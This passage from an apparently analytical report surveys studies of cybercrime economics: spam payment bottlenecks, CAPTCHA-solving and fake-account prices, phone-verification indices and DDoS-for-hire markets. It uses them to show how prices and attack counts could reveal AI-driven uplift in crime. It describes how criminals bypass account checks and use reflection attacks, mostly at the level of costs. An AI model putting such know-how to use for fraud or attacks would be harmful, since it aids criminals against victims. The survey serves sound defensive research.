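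The team grouped pages that looked alike and picked out those selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or pirated software. These shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programmes. Counting domains would have been very misleading, because one botnet, Rustock, accounted for 13.6 million of the 17.8 million domains in the data. Nearly all of those were junk that its operators had put into their messages to clog up blacklists.

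Visiting a website in a browser doesn't reveal which bank receives a customer's payment, so the researchers placed orders themselves. They found a card issuer that would create a new card for each order and supply the full transaction record, which identified the merchant's bank. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. Of those 56 orders, 49 arrived. Because each affiliate programme handled payments centrally, a handful of purchases was enough to identify the bank used by thousands of websites.

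Test purchases raise an ethical problem because the money goes to criminals. The team bought only non-prescription remedies, replicas, and software for which it already had a licence, and no programme received more than $277. Savage told ;login: that getting the university's permission took at least a year.

The 76 authorised purchases went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. The team could not observe sales, so this percentage is a share of advertising. A programme that advertised heavily but sold little would count for more than it should.

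Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains, but it was a weaker target because a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar from any of about 900 accredited registrars. Hosting was available from $30 a month. A new bank account, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and even the intermediaries who specialised in risky businesses needed at least five days and held back part of the revenue. Few banks would knowingly take such customers.

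Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged each input by what its loss would cost the business:

damage = cost of a replacement + revenue lost while finding it

A hypothetical shop that earns $10,000 a day would lose about $420 if it took an hour to replace a lost domain. Losing its bank for two weeks would cost it $140,000, plus the cost of the new account. Defenders had focused mostly on the email itself, which everyone could see and spammers could easily send again. When the team kept buying for another four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list, so the supply of willing banks seems to have been small.

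### Scarce inputs and expensive inputs

The bank was the bottleneck but not the largest expense. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the accounts of three pharmacy programmes with over $185 million in sales, using records that rival programmes had hacked and leaked from each other. Its most detailed figures cover seven months of 2010 at RX-Promotion, which took in $7.8 million.

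| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Domains, servers and hosting | 2.3% |
| Other costs | 12.5% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

Halving the price of payment processing would have saved RX-Promotion less than 7 per cent of its revenue. But when the programme could no longer process payments for controlled drugs, its sales fell, it had to pay large fines, and it made a loss in at least one month. An input's share of costs determines how much a criminal gains when it gets cheaper, but its scarcity limits how much crime the business can carry out. A model that made advertising much cheaper might eventually reduce the 38 per cent that went on commissions, and so raise profits substantially, without making it any easier to find a bank to process payments.

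In the leaked records, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 per cent of each programme's revenue, while the median affiliate of one programme, GlavMed, earned $292 a year in commissions. If spam is typical, a model that draws in thousands of beginners may increase crime less than one that makes a few dozen experts somewhat more productive.

The theory about banks was soon tested in practice. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the merchants' accounts to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes over two years through 429 successful orders. One large software company targeted every programme selling pirated copies of its products and pursued each new account as it appeared. Several programmes closed, and one forum member wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM"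 was the trade's name for pirated software).

Pharmacies coped better. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generics, which gave brand owners less to complain about, and many disguised the nature of their transactions. Others asked new customers for identity documents to keep investigators out, but this also drove away real buyers. An affiliate of one such programme reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through.

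The figures show a weaker effect than the forum posts suggest. After an account went out of use, McCoy and colleagues found no later successful purchase from the same programme in 21 per cent of cases where someone had complained about the account and 18 per cent where nobody had. That difference is small, and only 48 accounts had attracted complaints. The effect on where programmes banked is clearer, as they had moved to a different bank in 69 per cent of cases with a complaint and 45 per cent of those without. Pressure on the bottleneck evidently raised costs and caused delays, but only relentless pressure put a programme out of business.

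Test purchases also became harder to interpret as sellers learned about them. Pharmacies phoned first-time customers, and some shops refused cards from issuers that investigators were known to use. A failed order could mean either that the shop had lost its bank or that it had recognised the researcher.

### The same accounting for a fraud that uses AI

To apply this method to AI misuse, a researcher would price every input, from the first contact with a victim to money the criminal can spend, and estimate how long each would take to replace. Only after that would the researcher ask which inputs AI can supply. Starting with what models do well would focus the study on writing messages, much as the anti-spam industry concentrated on the email.

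The figures in this example are invented. A group talks people into putting money into a fake investment scheme. Each month it finds ten victims, who pay $2,000 each. It receives the money through five bank accounts in other people's names, which cost $600 each. Each account can take two payments before the bank closes it.

| Input | Monthly cost | With AI | Time to replace | Can AI replace it? |
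|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details of possible victims | $300 | $300 | Hours | No, though it can sort them |
| Messaging accounts | $200 | $200 | Hours | No |
| Fake investment website | $500 | $50 | A day | Mostly |
| Staff who chat with victims | $6,000 | $600 | Weeks | Mostly |
| Bank accounts | $3,000 | $3,000 | Weeks | No |
| Total | $10,000 | $4,150 | | |

AI cuts the group's costs by 58.5 per cent, from $1,000 to $415 per victim. Staff and bank accounts were both hard to replace before AI, but now only the accounts are. The model could perhaps hold three times as many conversations, but the group still can't collect from more than ten people a month, so the fraud is no more common even though it is much more profitable.

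That raises what the group would pay for another account, which would let it collect from two more victims. Suppose its other costs rise in proportion to the number of victims. Before AI these were $700 per victim, so an extra account was worth up to 2 × ($2,000 − $700), or $2,600. With AI they are $115 per victim, and the account is worth up to $3,770. The accounts are a complementary input, like other cash-out services, so a researcher looking for uplift in this fraud should watch their price. However, the price would also rise if banks got better at closing accounts.

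Filling in such a table with real figures would be much harder than it was for spam. The spam researchers had access to an infiltrated botnet, the operators' own servers and the business records of two rivals who leaked each other's data. Without such access, even basic quantities are uncertain. McCoy and colleagues note that one earlier study estimated about 86,000 orders a month for seven leading pharmacy programmes, while another, using a different technique, estimated more than 640,000 for online pharmacies. For the investment fraud, an outsider might find advertised prices for contact details and bank accounts, but probably not staff wages or the number of victims.

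Spammers also sent enormous numbers of messages, which is why researchers could measure a conversion rate of one in 12 million. By contrast, a group with ten victims a month could easily have five or eighteen in another month by chance, so a researcher would need records from many groups, or over a long time, to detect a 20 per cent improvement due to AI.

The bottleneck may also have changed since 2012. Spam shops mostly sent their customers real goods, and those customers expected to pay by card, which is why the banks mattered so much. Shops that lost their card processing tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead, by all accounts without success. Someone who has spent weeks winning a victim's trust may find it easier to get a payment in cryptocurrency. If a model can do that persuading, the group in the example might not need the bank accounts, in which case AI would have removed the need for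 the scarce input without replacing it.

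## Input prices as a test of defences: fake accounts, phone checks and CAPTCHAs

Researchers can rarely see a fraud group's financial records, but anyone can look up the price of a fake account. Websites try to stop people from registering accounts in bulk by making them solve a CAPTCHA, confirm an email address or type in a code from a text message. Sellers offer ways past each of these checks. If getting past a check costs one cent, the check adds about one cent to the cost of a fake account. A falling price may mean that the check has become weaker or that sellers have found a cheaper way to beat it, possibly with AI.

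### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) measured the cost of beating CAPTCHAs by buying answers from eight solving services. Over about five months they sent the services puzzles from popular websites, one every five minutes, and did not use the answers to get into any site. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand. All but one got 86 to 89 per cent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

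A wrong or late answer is worthless to the customer, so the team also worked out what the useful answers cost:

price per working unit = asking price / share of units that work

If a service charges $2 per thousand answers and 70 per cent of them are both correct and fast enough, a thousand useful answers cost $2.86. The cheapest service was therefore not always the best value. For customers who needed an answer within eight seconds, the $20 service was better value than a $2 one.

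These services paid people to type in the answers because software had largely failed as a business. One program that the team tested solved 18 per cent of the puzzles in use when it came out, while people solved 75 to 90 per cent, and the CAPTCHA provider soon changed the puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write. With workers available at 50 cents per thousand puzzles, it would have to solve 20 million to recover that cost, and a website could change its puzzles long before then. Likewise, an AI model could be very good at CAPTCHAs without changing the price, if people will do the work for less.

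Advertised wages for workers fell by more than 90 per cent, from as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved in 2007 to about $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009, and 50 to 75 cents in 2010. They fell because recruiters had moved on from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, and because the services were undercutting one another. Better software contributed little. Anyone using these prices to measure the effect of a new image-recognition program might easily have attributed the drop to the program.

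Prices rose when a puzzle got harder. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA on one of its sites that required people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one service offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers needed 39 seconds instead of 17 and got only 46.5 per cent right, so the difficulty had increased by more than the price.

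A price like this shows which attackers a defence can deter. Using the earlier estimate of what Storm's pharmacy spam earned, Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a spammer paying $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs would recover the cost of solving one after sending about 100 messages. Such a small charge discourages only the least profitable schemes. A very successful defence may leave no price to record. After Google started asking some people for a phone code as well as a CAPTCHA, the team heard that Gmail accounts, which used to sell for $8 per thousand, had become hard to find at any price.

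### A flat price after a mass suspension

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), researchers bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. Krebs on Security (2013) put the total cost at more than $5,000. The median price was 4 cents per account, and no merchant tracked over a long period raised its price by more than 3 cents. Merchants filled 70 per cent of orders within a day. Thomas and colleagues took the steady prices and quick delivery as signs that Twitter was putting very little pressure on the sellers.

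The merchants registered accounts with software that left patterns in the names, email addresses and sign-up process. The team used its purchases to find these patterns and identify several million accounts. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95 per cent of all the accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including those already sold.

Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90 per cent of them by the time they arrived. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879, of which 54 per cent were dead on arrival. The merchants had not raised their prices appreciably. Taking the median price and assuming that every account had worked before the suspension, the cost of a working account looks like this:

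| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking price | 4 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Share working on arrival | 100% (assumed) | 10% | 46% |
| Price per working account | 4 cents | 40 cents | 8.7 cents |

The price per working account rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, while the list price stayed flat. The tenfold figure assumes that every account worked at the start, which is slightly generous because Twitter eventually suspended 8 per cent of the unused accounts that the team had bought earlier. If only 92 per cent of accounts counted as working at the start, the increase would be 9.2 times.

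The calculation is further complicated by replacements. Many merchants promised to replace faulty accounts within 48 hours, and a buyer who got working replacements would have lost time instead of money. But when the team asked for some, one merchant replied that all of its stock was gone and that every other seller had the same problem. Another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Perhaps the merchants didn't raise prices because they expected to restock within weeks and didn't want to annoy customers. The shortage showed up in failed orders and missing listings, which a record of asking prices would have left out.

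Stockpiling also delays the market's response. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's stock was typically almost a year old. If a new AI tool made registration cheaper today, merchants might still be selling accounts made the old way for the next month.

The study also tried to estimate how much individual checks add to the price of an account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, so confirmation seemed to add about 56 per cent. The email addresses sold for only $5 or $6 per thousand, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that the rest of the difference reflects the effort of answering the confirmation message. It could also reflect differences between sellers, since a few merchants did not confirm addresses.

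CAPTCHAs hindered the merchants but barely affected the price of an account. When Twitter required one, 92 per cent of the merchants' attempts to register failed. But attempts cost them almost nothing, and they avoided the puzzle for 65 per cent of the accounts the team bought by spreading registrations over thousands of internet addresses. A check can greatly reduce how many accounts a seller makes per hour without making each one much more expensive.

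### How cheap phone numbers lowered the price of Google accounts

Phone checks cost attackers far more than CAPTCHAs. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues spent ten months tracking the prices of 14 merchants and buying 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. Google also gave them a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse. Accounts with phone verification cost 10 to 100 times as much as those without, while human CAPTCHA solving cost 70 cents per thousand.

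Merchants charged between $85 and $500 per thousand accounts. In the first batch, every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 per cent of them within a month. A buyer who needs accounts for a month therefore pays about three times the list price for each account that still works, while a buyer who sends spam on the first day pays only the list price.

During the study, the market price fell by 30 to 40 per cent, although accounts costing over $150 per thousand held their value. The researchers traced the fall mainly to free internet phone services. At one stage, solving one CAPTCHA gave a merchant enough phone numbers to verify 25 accounts, and accounts verified through such services made up 60 to 80 per cent of those Google disabled between October and January. In January Google blocked some internet phone numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned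 to its earlier level. When the team bought more accounts in April, only 12 per cent used the most heavily abused phone company, down from 80 per cent.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that prices can give early warning of a failing defence. Their evidence is stronger than a price drop alone, because the price recovered once Google removed the suspected cause, and the phone records show merchants changing their methods at the same time. Still, it comes from one episode in one market. The researchers also suspected that short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia had contributed to the fall, and Google restricted some of those in January too, so the effects of the two causes can't be separated using prices alone.

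One phone number can verify several accounts, so the phone cost per account can be lower than the price of the number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate this cost in *Identity Amortization* from the 2014 figures. A merchant could buy a verification code for 14 cents and use it for one account, or buy a SIM card for 14 to 42 cents and, they assume, use it for five. The CAPTCHA and email address added 0.57 cents per account.

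| Method | Phone cost per account | Total cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| One code for each account | 14 cents | 14.6 cents |
| Cheapest SIM card, shared by five accounts | 2.8 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Dearest SIM card, shared by five accounts | 8.4 cents | 9.0 cents |

An analyst who assumed that every account needed its own phone number would overestimate the cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. The cheapest Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, and a merchant who bought a separate code for each would have lost money at that price. Maleki and colleagues point out that this is consistent with merchants sharing numbers between accounts but does not prove it, since they may have had an even cheaper source of numbers.

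### A daily index of verification prices

The Twitter and Google studies each covered less than a year and a single company's accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced a much broader measure, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. It records the daily price of receiving a verification code by text message for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The index covers OpenAI, so it might also help to measure how well an AI developer keeps out banned users.

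The index takes its figures from vendors' automated price lists. The researchers found 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the average price gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. These are asking prices, and a large stock may mean either that a vendor sells a lot or that nobody is buying.

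Phone verification prices vary widely between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Quality also varies between vendors. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent. If both charged 10 cents and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost 48 cents from the first and at most 11 cents from the second.

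Price differences between platforms are harder to interpret. Dek explains that a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, recovering its cost from those in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and profiting from the rest. A verification for an obscure shopping app may therefore be cheap because another customer has already paid for the card, so its price is a poor measure of the app's defences. An index of paid verifications also leaves out free disposable numbers, whose text messages are displayed on public websites. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these websites, found that their use for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions.

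The researchers also compared prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so anyone trying to influence voters needs a local one, whereas a Facebook account from any country will do. That would explain the difference between platforms, but prices would also rise if the messaging services or phone companies became stricter before a vote. A fall in vendors' stocks, which the index also records, could indicate more buying, though stricter checks could shrink stocks too.

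### Reading AI in the price of an account

AI may increase the demand for accounts, because a language model can keep up conversations under many names at once and each name needs an account. Cambridge's announcement mentions an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to run automated conversations. Such networks also need phone numbers, so the price of numbers should rise if AI makes the networks cheap to run. However, one convincing persona might replace many crude ones. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes AI-run accounts that join existing discussions instead of flooding them with spam. An operator running such accounts could need fewer of them than a spammer.

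AI may also make accounts cheaper to create by solving CAPTCHAs, writing profiles and filling in forms, though ordinary software already does much of this. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues automated registration on four of seven platforms. They could not automate it on the Russian network VKontakte, which accepts new users only through its mobile app, and they thought that doing so would require an AI system able to operate a phone.

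No model can produce a working SIM card, though, which limits the savings. At 2014 prices, a CAPTCHA cost 0.07 cents, which was 0.5 per cent of the cost of an account with its own number and 2 per cent of the cost with the cheapest shared SIM. If AI had made CAPTCHA solving free, the change in the price of an account would have been too small to notice. A verification index is therefore much better at detecting extra demand for phone numbers than savings on the other steps.

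Comparing the price of a verification with that of a finished account is one way to look for those savings. If AI were making the other steps much cheaper, finished accounts should fall in price while verifications held steady or rose. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2025, the lowest verification prices for X and VKontakte fell while finished accounts became more expensive. Better detection is a likely reason, since the average share of fake accounts removed within five weeks of the team's test purchases rose from 13 per cent to 50.4 per cent across all the platforms. AI could still have reduced the sellers' costs in that period, but stronger defences would have hidden the effect on prices.

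Removal rates also change the comparison between platforms. A fake account cost about 1.3 euro cents on X and 0.8 on Instagram, but X removed 82 per cent of the fake accounts in the test and Instagram only 22 per cent. Each surviving account therefore cost roughly 7.2 cents on X and 1.0 on Instagram. These figures are approximate because the removal rates come from accounts that sold likes and comments, and accounts for sale may be removed at a different rate.

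Neither source is ideal for studying AI. The Cambridge data begin in July 2024, more than a year after chatbots came into wide use, so they contain no earlier prices for comparison. The NATO centre has account prices going back to 2020, but its surveys are roughly annual, too far apart to show what happened after a particular model came out. Daily prices could show that, unless something else disturbed the market in the same weeks, as happened in September 2025, when vendors stopped offering Russian numbers after Russia banned people from registering accounts on others' behalf.

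## Denial-of-service for hire: steady prices, changing volumes and vendor turnover

Researchers can see what sellers ask for fake accounts, but rarely how many they sell. For denial-of-service attacks, they can also count the attacks, and they know the exact days on which police disrupted the trade. This lets them see how a criminal market reacts to a sudden change, including changes that don't appear in prices.

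### What a subscription buys

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, usually by subscription. In December 2022, a month of unlimited ten-minute attacks cost about $20, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. These attacks can cut off a home internet connection or a poorly defended website, and customers mostly use them against opponents in online games.

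The price of a booter subscription seems to have changed little in a decade. *Rent to Pwn* (Karami and McCoy, 2013) gives $10 to $30 a month for a basic subscription. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) reports a median price of $10 for the cheapest one-month subscriptions, bought from 15 booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives $10 to $20 as typical. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) mentions that Polish police arrested four people in 2025 who were accused of running sites that charged as little as €10. These figures come from different groups of booters, so they would not reveal a small or brief change.

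Customers may also get more or less for the same money. In 2013 longer attacks, or several at once, cost $50 to $200 a month, and a booter could move some of those features into its basic package without changing the price. But Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Aftermath* that many websites now use protection services that filter out hostile traffic, which raises the quality-adjusted price for anyone attacking them. A subscription also covers any number of attacks, so attacks can double while prices and revenue stay the same.

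Customer records show that price and volume are only loosely connected. Karami and colleagues analysed leaked databases from two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser, and eight weeks of data they copied from the public pages of a third, which they call VDO.

| Booter | Period | Registered users | Paying subscribers | Revenue | Attacks | Revenue per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | 18 months to March 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | $35,382 | 483,373 | 7 cents |
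| Lizard Stresser | First two weeks, from December 2014 | 12,935 | 176 | $3,368 | 15,998 | 21 cents |
| VDO | Eight weeks to February 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | $52,773 (estimate) | 138,010 | 38 cents |

Revenue per attack differed by a factor of five, partly because the records cover different lengths of time. The figure is too high when the records cover only a few weeks, because customers have paid for a month and not yet used all of it.

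Leaks also give a rough idea of profits. Customers of a smaller service, TwBooter, launched 48,844 attacks in 52 days in early 2013. Karami and McCoy estimated its income at $7,727 a month and the rent for its nine servers at $250 to $300 each, or about a third of that income. The rest had to compensate the operator for his or her time and the risk of arrest, and leave a profit. Leaked records of vDOS, a booter at the top of the market, showed earnings of $618,000, which Krebs on Security (2016) considered a conservative figure.

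Software cost booter operators almost nothing, because the source code of several booters had leaked and newcomers could copy it. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2015), McCoy listed the leaked code among the reasons booters had multiplied over the previous two years, along with profits, growing demand from gamers and cheaper infrastructure. An AI model that writes code therefore saves little for someone opening a booter, and even a very capable model might not change the price.

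### Two ways to count attacks every week

A leaked database lists individual attacks, but it covers only one booter and ends on the day of the leak. Researchers use attack counters and decoy servers to get a continuous record.

About 70 per cent of booters display a running total of their attacks to convince visitors that the service works. Anyone who records the totals weekly can calculate how many attacks took place each week. Operators have a reason to exaggerate, so Collier and colleagues checked for made-up totals. They excluded one booter whose totals were too often multiples of 1,000. They found in leaked source code that the counters displayed the number of entries in the attack log. Statistical tests on the ten busiest booters showed the variation one would expect from real activity.

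Researchers use decoy servers to record attacks. Many booters use reflection, sending small requests to badly configured machines and forging the victim's address as the sender's, so that the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys look like these machines. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the victim's address and the time but does not pass on the attack. Collier and colleagues counted an attack whenever a single decoy received more than five packets (small units of data) aimed at the same victim, and considered it over after 15 minutes without further packets.

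Leaked logs from one large booter, Webstresser, show that the decoys recorded 97 per cent of its attacks of three common types, but only a third of all its probable reflection attacks. The decoys also miss attacks that don't use reflection. They are therefore better for tracking changes in the number of attacks than for measuring the total, and they track changes reliably only while booters keep using the same methods.

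The weekly totals from counters and decoys had a correlation of only 0.47, but their large drops came at the same times and lasted for similar periods. An operator who inflates a counter doesn't affect the decoy totals, so a drop in both is much stronger evidence that attacks fell than a drop in only one.

### Arrests, sentences, adverts and takedowns

Collier and colleagues had five years of decoy data, from 2014 to 2019, in which to look for the effects of police action. They used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates how many attacks there would have been without an event and compares this with the actual number. For the weeks from June 2016 to April 2019, when attacks were growing steadily, their model has roughly this form:

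log(expected attacks) = *a* + *b* × week + month + Easter + *d* × disruption

The month and Easter terms allow for seasonal patterns, since young people launch more attacks during school holidays. "Disruption" is 1 in the weeks affected by an event and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects are proportional. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *d* was −0.393, and e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, so there were 32 per cent fewer attacks than expected. The trend, *b*, was about 0.01, or growth of 1 per cent a week. At that rate attacks would rise by two-thirds in a year, so if the count stayed level, something could have suppressed attacks.

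The model is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than they would if each attack were independent. Attack counts vary this much because one customer may launch dozens in an evening. Five events coincided with a statistically significant fall in attacks.

| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
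| Sentencing of a man linked to vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser and arrests | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The largest number is probably the least reliable. For a follow-up study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier, Thomas and colleagues interviewed booter operators, who said they rarely noticed court cases. For one of the two sentencing events, the booters' own counters showed no drop. The researchers suspect that other events disrupted the market in those weeks, such as large booters closing temporarily for unrelated reasons.

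Arrests alone seem to have achieved little. The follow-up identified 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of those campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect. The other two, the Webstresser and FBI operations, also took websites offline.

The researchers found these effects by first looking for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and then searching for events that matched. With so many arrests, court cases and closures to choose from, some drops would have matched an event by chance, so the evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Differences between countries make some of the links more believable. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia, where operators had less to fear from Western police. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, which the researchers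 put down to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

The effect of advertising is easier to believe because British attacks can be compared with American ones. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues indexed British and American attacks to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks started growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

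### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police carried out a much larger operation on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters then operating. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that showed a warning to people who had registered.

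Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 real booters came back after the first wave, typically within 19 hours, and that all 11 came back after the second, typically within 42 hours. Operators bought new domains, announced them on Telegram and gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. But the new sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones.

The first wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, and the effect lasted at most about six weeks. Twelve days after the seizures, Light Blue Touchpaper had predicted a longer disruption. Vu and colleagues based their estimate on two decoy networks (Hopscotch and AmpPot), attack alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the counters of 207 booters. They fitted the same kind of model as in the 2019 study to each of these four sources, and also tested Christmas 2021, when there was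 no takedown. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Source | December 2022 takedown | May 2023 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | +27% (not significant) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | −33% (not significant) | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout alerts, attacks of the type booters favour | −16% | +3% (not significant) | −18% |
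| Booters' counters | −13% | 0% (not significant) | −9% (not significant) |

All four sources show a significant fall in attacks in December 2022, but two of them show a fall of about the same size a year earlier, without any police action. Someone with only the Hopscotch data could reasonably have concluded that attacks drop every Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their December estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

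The conclusion that the second wave had no effect also needs more than one source. The AmpPot estimate is compatible with anything from a 58 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise, so by itself it is poor evidence for that conclusion. The Netscout and counter estimates are much more precise and make a fall of more than about 10 per cent unlikely.

The market also recovered differently from 2018. After the FBI operation that year, one surviving booter ended up with about 60 per cent of reported attacks. In 2022 and 2023, the two largest booters, which together accounted for more than half, survived both waves but grew only at their earlier pace. Most of the recovery came from small new booters.

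Prices would have shown little of this. Vu and colleagues still put the price of a month's unlimited attacks at about $20, the same as just before the first wave. These studies tracked attacks and websites week by week but recorded prices only occasionally, so they could have missed a small or brief increase if greater risk made operators charge more, as in the drug trade.

### Counting sellers

Vendor churn can reveal changes that prices miss, provided that researchers can tell who is new. If a market has *N* sellers at the start of a month, then

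entry rate = sellers who arrive during the month / *N*

exit rate = sellers who leave during the month / *N*

The survival rate is the share of sellers still trading a given time after they started. Some sellers are still in business when a study ends, which complicates the calculation because nobody knows how long they will last. Leaving them out would make sellers look shorter-lived than they are. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each seller only for as long as researchers can observe it. Suppose two of ten booters close in their first month, so 80 per cent survive. The study ends before three others start their second month. If one of the remaining five closes in its second month, 80 per cent of those five survive, and the two-month survival rate is 80 per cent of 80 per cent, or 64 per cent.

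Karami and colleagues used this method to measure how long booters could keep a PayPal account. In 2014 they reported the accounts of 23 booters to PayPal, which investigated and suspended them. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to about three, and seven of the booters closed. Most of the others switched to other payment methods such as Bitcoin, which many customers did not want to use. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2 per cent of registered users paid, compared with 15 per cent at Asylum and 23 per cent at VDO.

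Churn figures depend heavily on whether a seller who returns under a new name counts as a new seller. Light Blue Touchpaper listed 108 working booters two days before the December 2022 seizures. If all 48 seized booters were on that list, the two ways of counting give very different results:

| | Each domain is a seller | Each operator is a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | 48 (44%) | 23 (21%) |
| Entries from returning booters | 25 (23%) | 0 |

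In May 2023 the first method would record 11 exits and 11 entries, and the second would record none. Vu and colleagues could link old sites to new ones because operators told their customers about the move. Of the 25 sites that returned in December, 19 had changed little more than the ending of their web address. NightmareStresser lost a domain in that wave and continued under a similar name until the US Justice Department seized it again in September 2026. Greig cites court documents that attribute hundreds of attacks to it since 2022, whereas Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, gives a figure of hundreds of thousands. The larger figure is more believable, since the booter was reporting 1,766 attacks a day shortly after the first seizure.

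A count of booters can also include the same producer several times, because some booters only resell the attacks of a larger one. Several of these resellers disappeared when police took down Webstresser. Entry is also harder to measure than exit. Collier and colleagues checked known booters every week but searched for new ones only occasionally, so several would appear in their data at once even if they had opened months apart.

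High churn has several possible causes, even when the counts are accurate. Leaked code and cheap servers make it easy to start a booter, and many beginners will fail or lose interest. Police action can produce a burst of exits, although Vu and colleagues found that several operators had already left voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave. Fraud adds sellers who never supply anything. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, perhaps half of the 75 booters still listed after the seizures did not work, and one that was among the ten busiest by its own counter had failed several tests. Consolidation also removes small sellers, as their customers move to a bigger one.

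Attack counts help to separate these causes. If sellers leave but the number of attacks holds steady, their customers have probably moved to other sellers. If sellers arrive but the decoys don't record an increase in attacks, the newcomers may be frauds or old sellers using new names. If AI made booters easier to run, we would expect more genuine newcomers, and more attacks unless they only took customers from existing booters. But cheaper servers or another leak of source code would have the same effect.

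### Applying the methods to AI misuse

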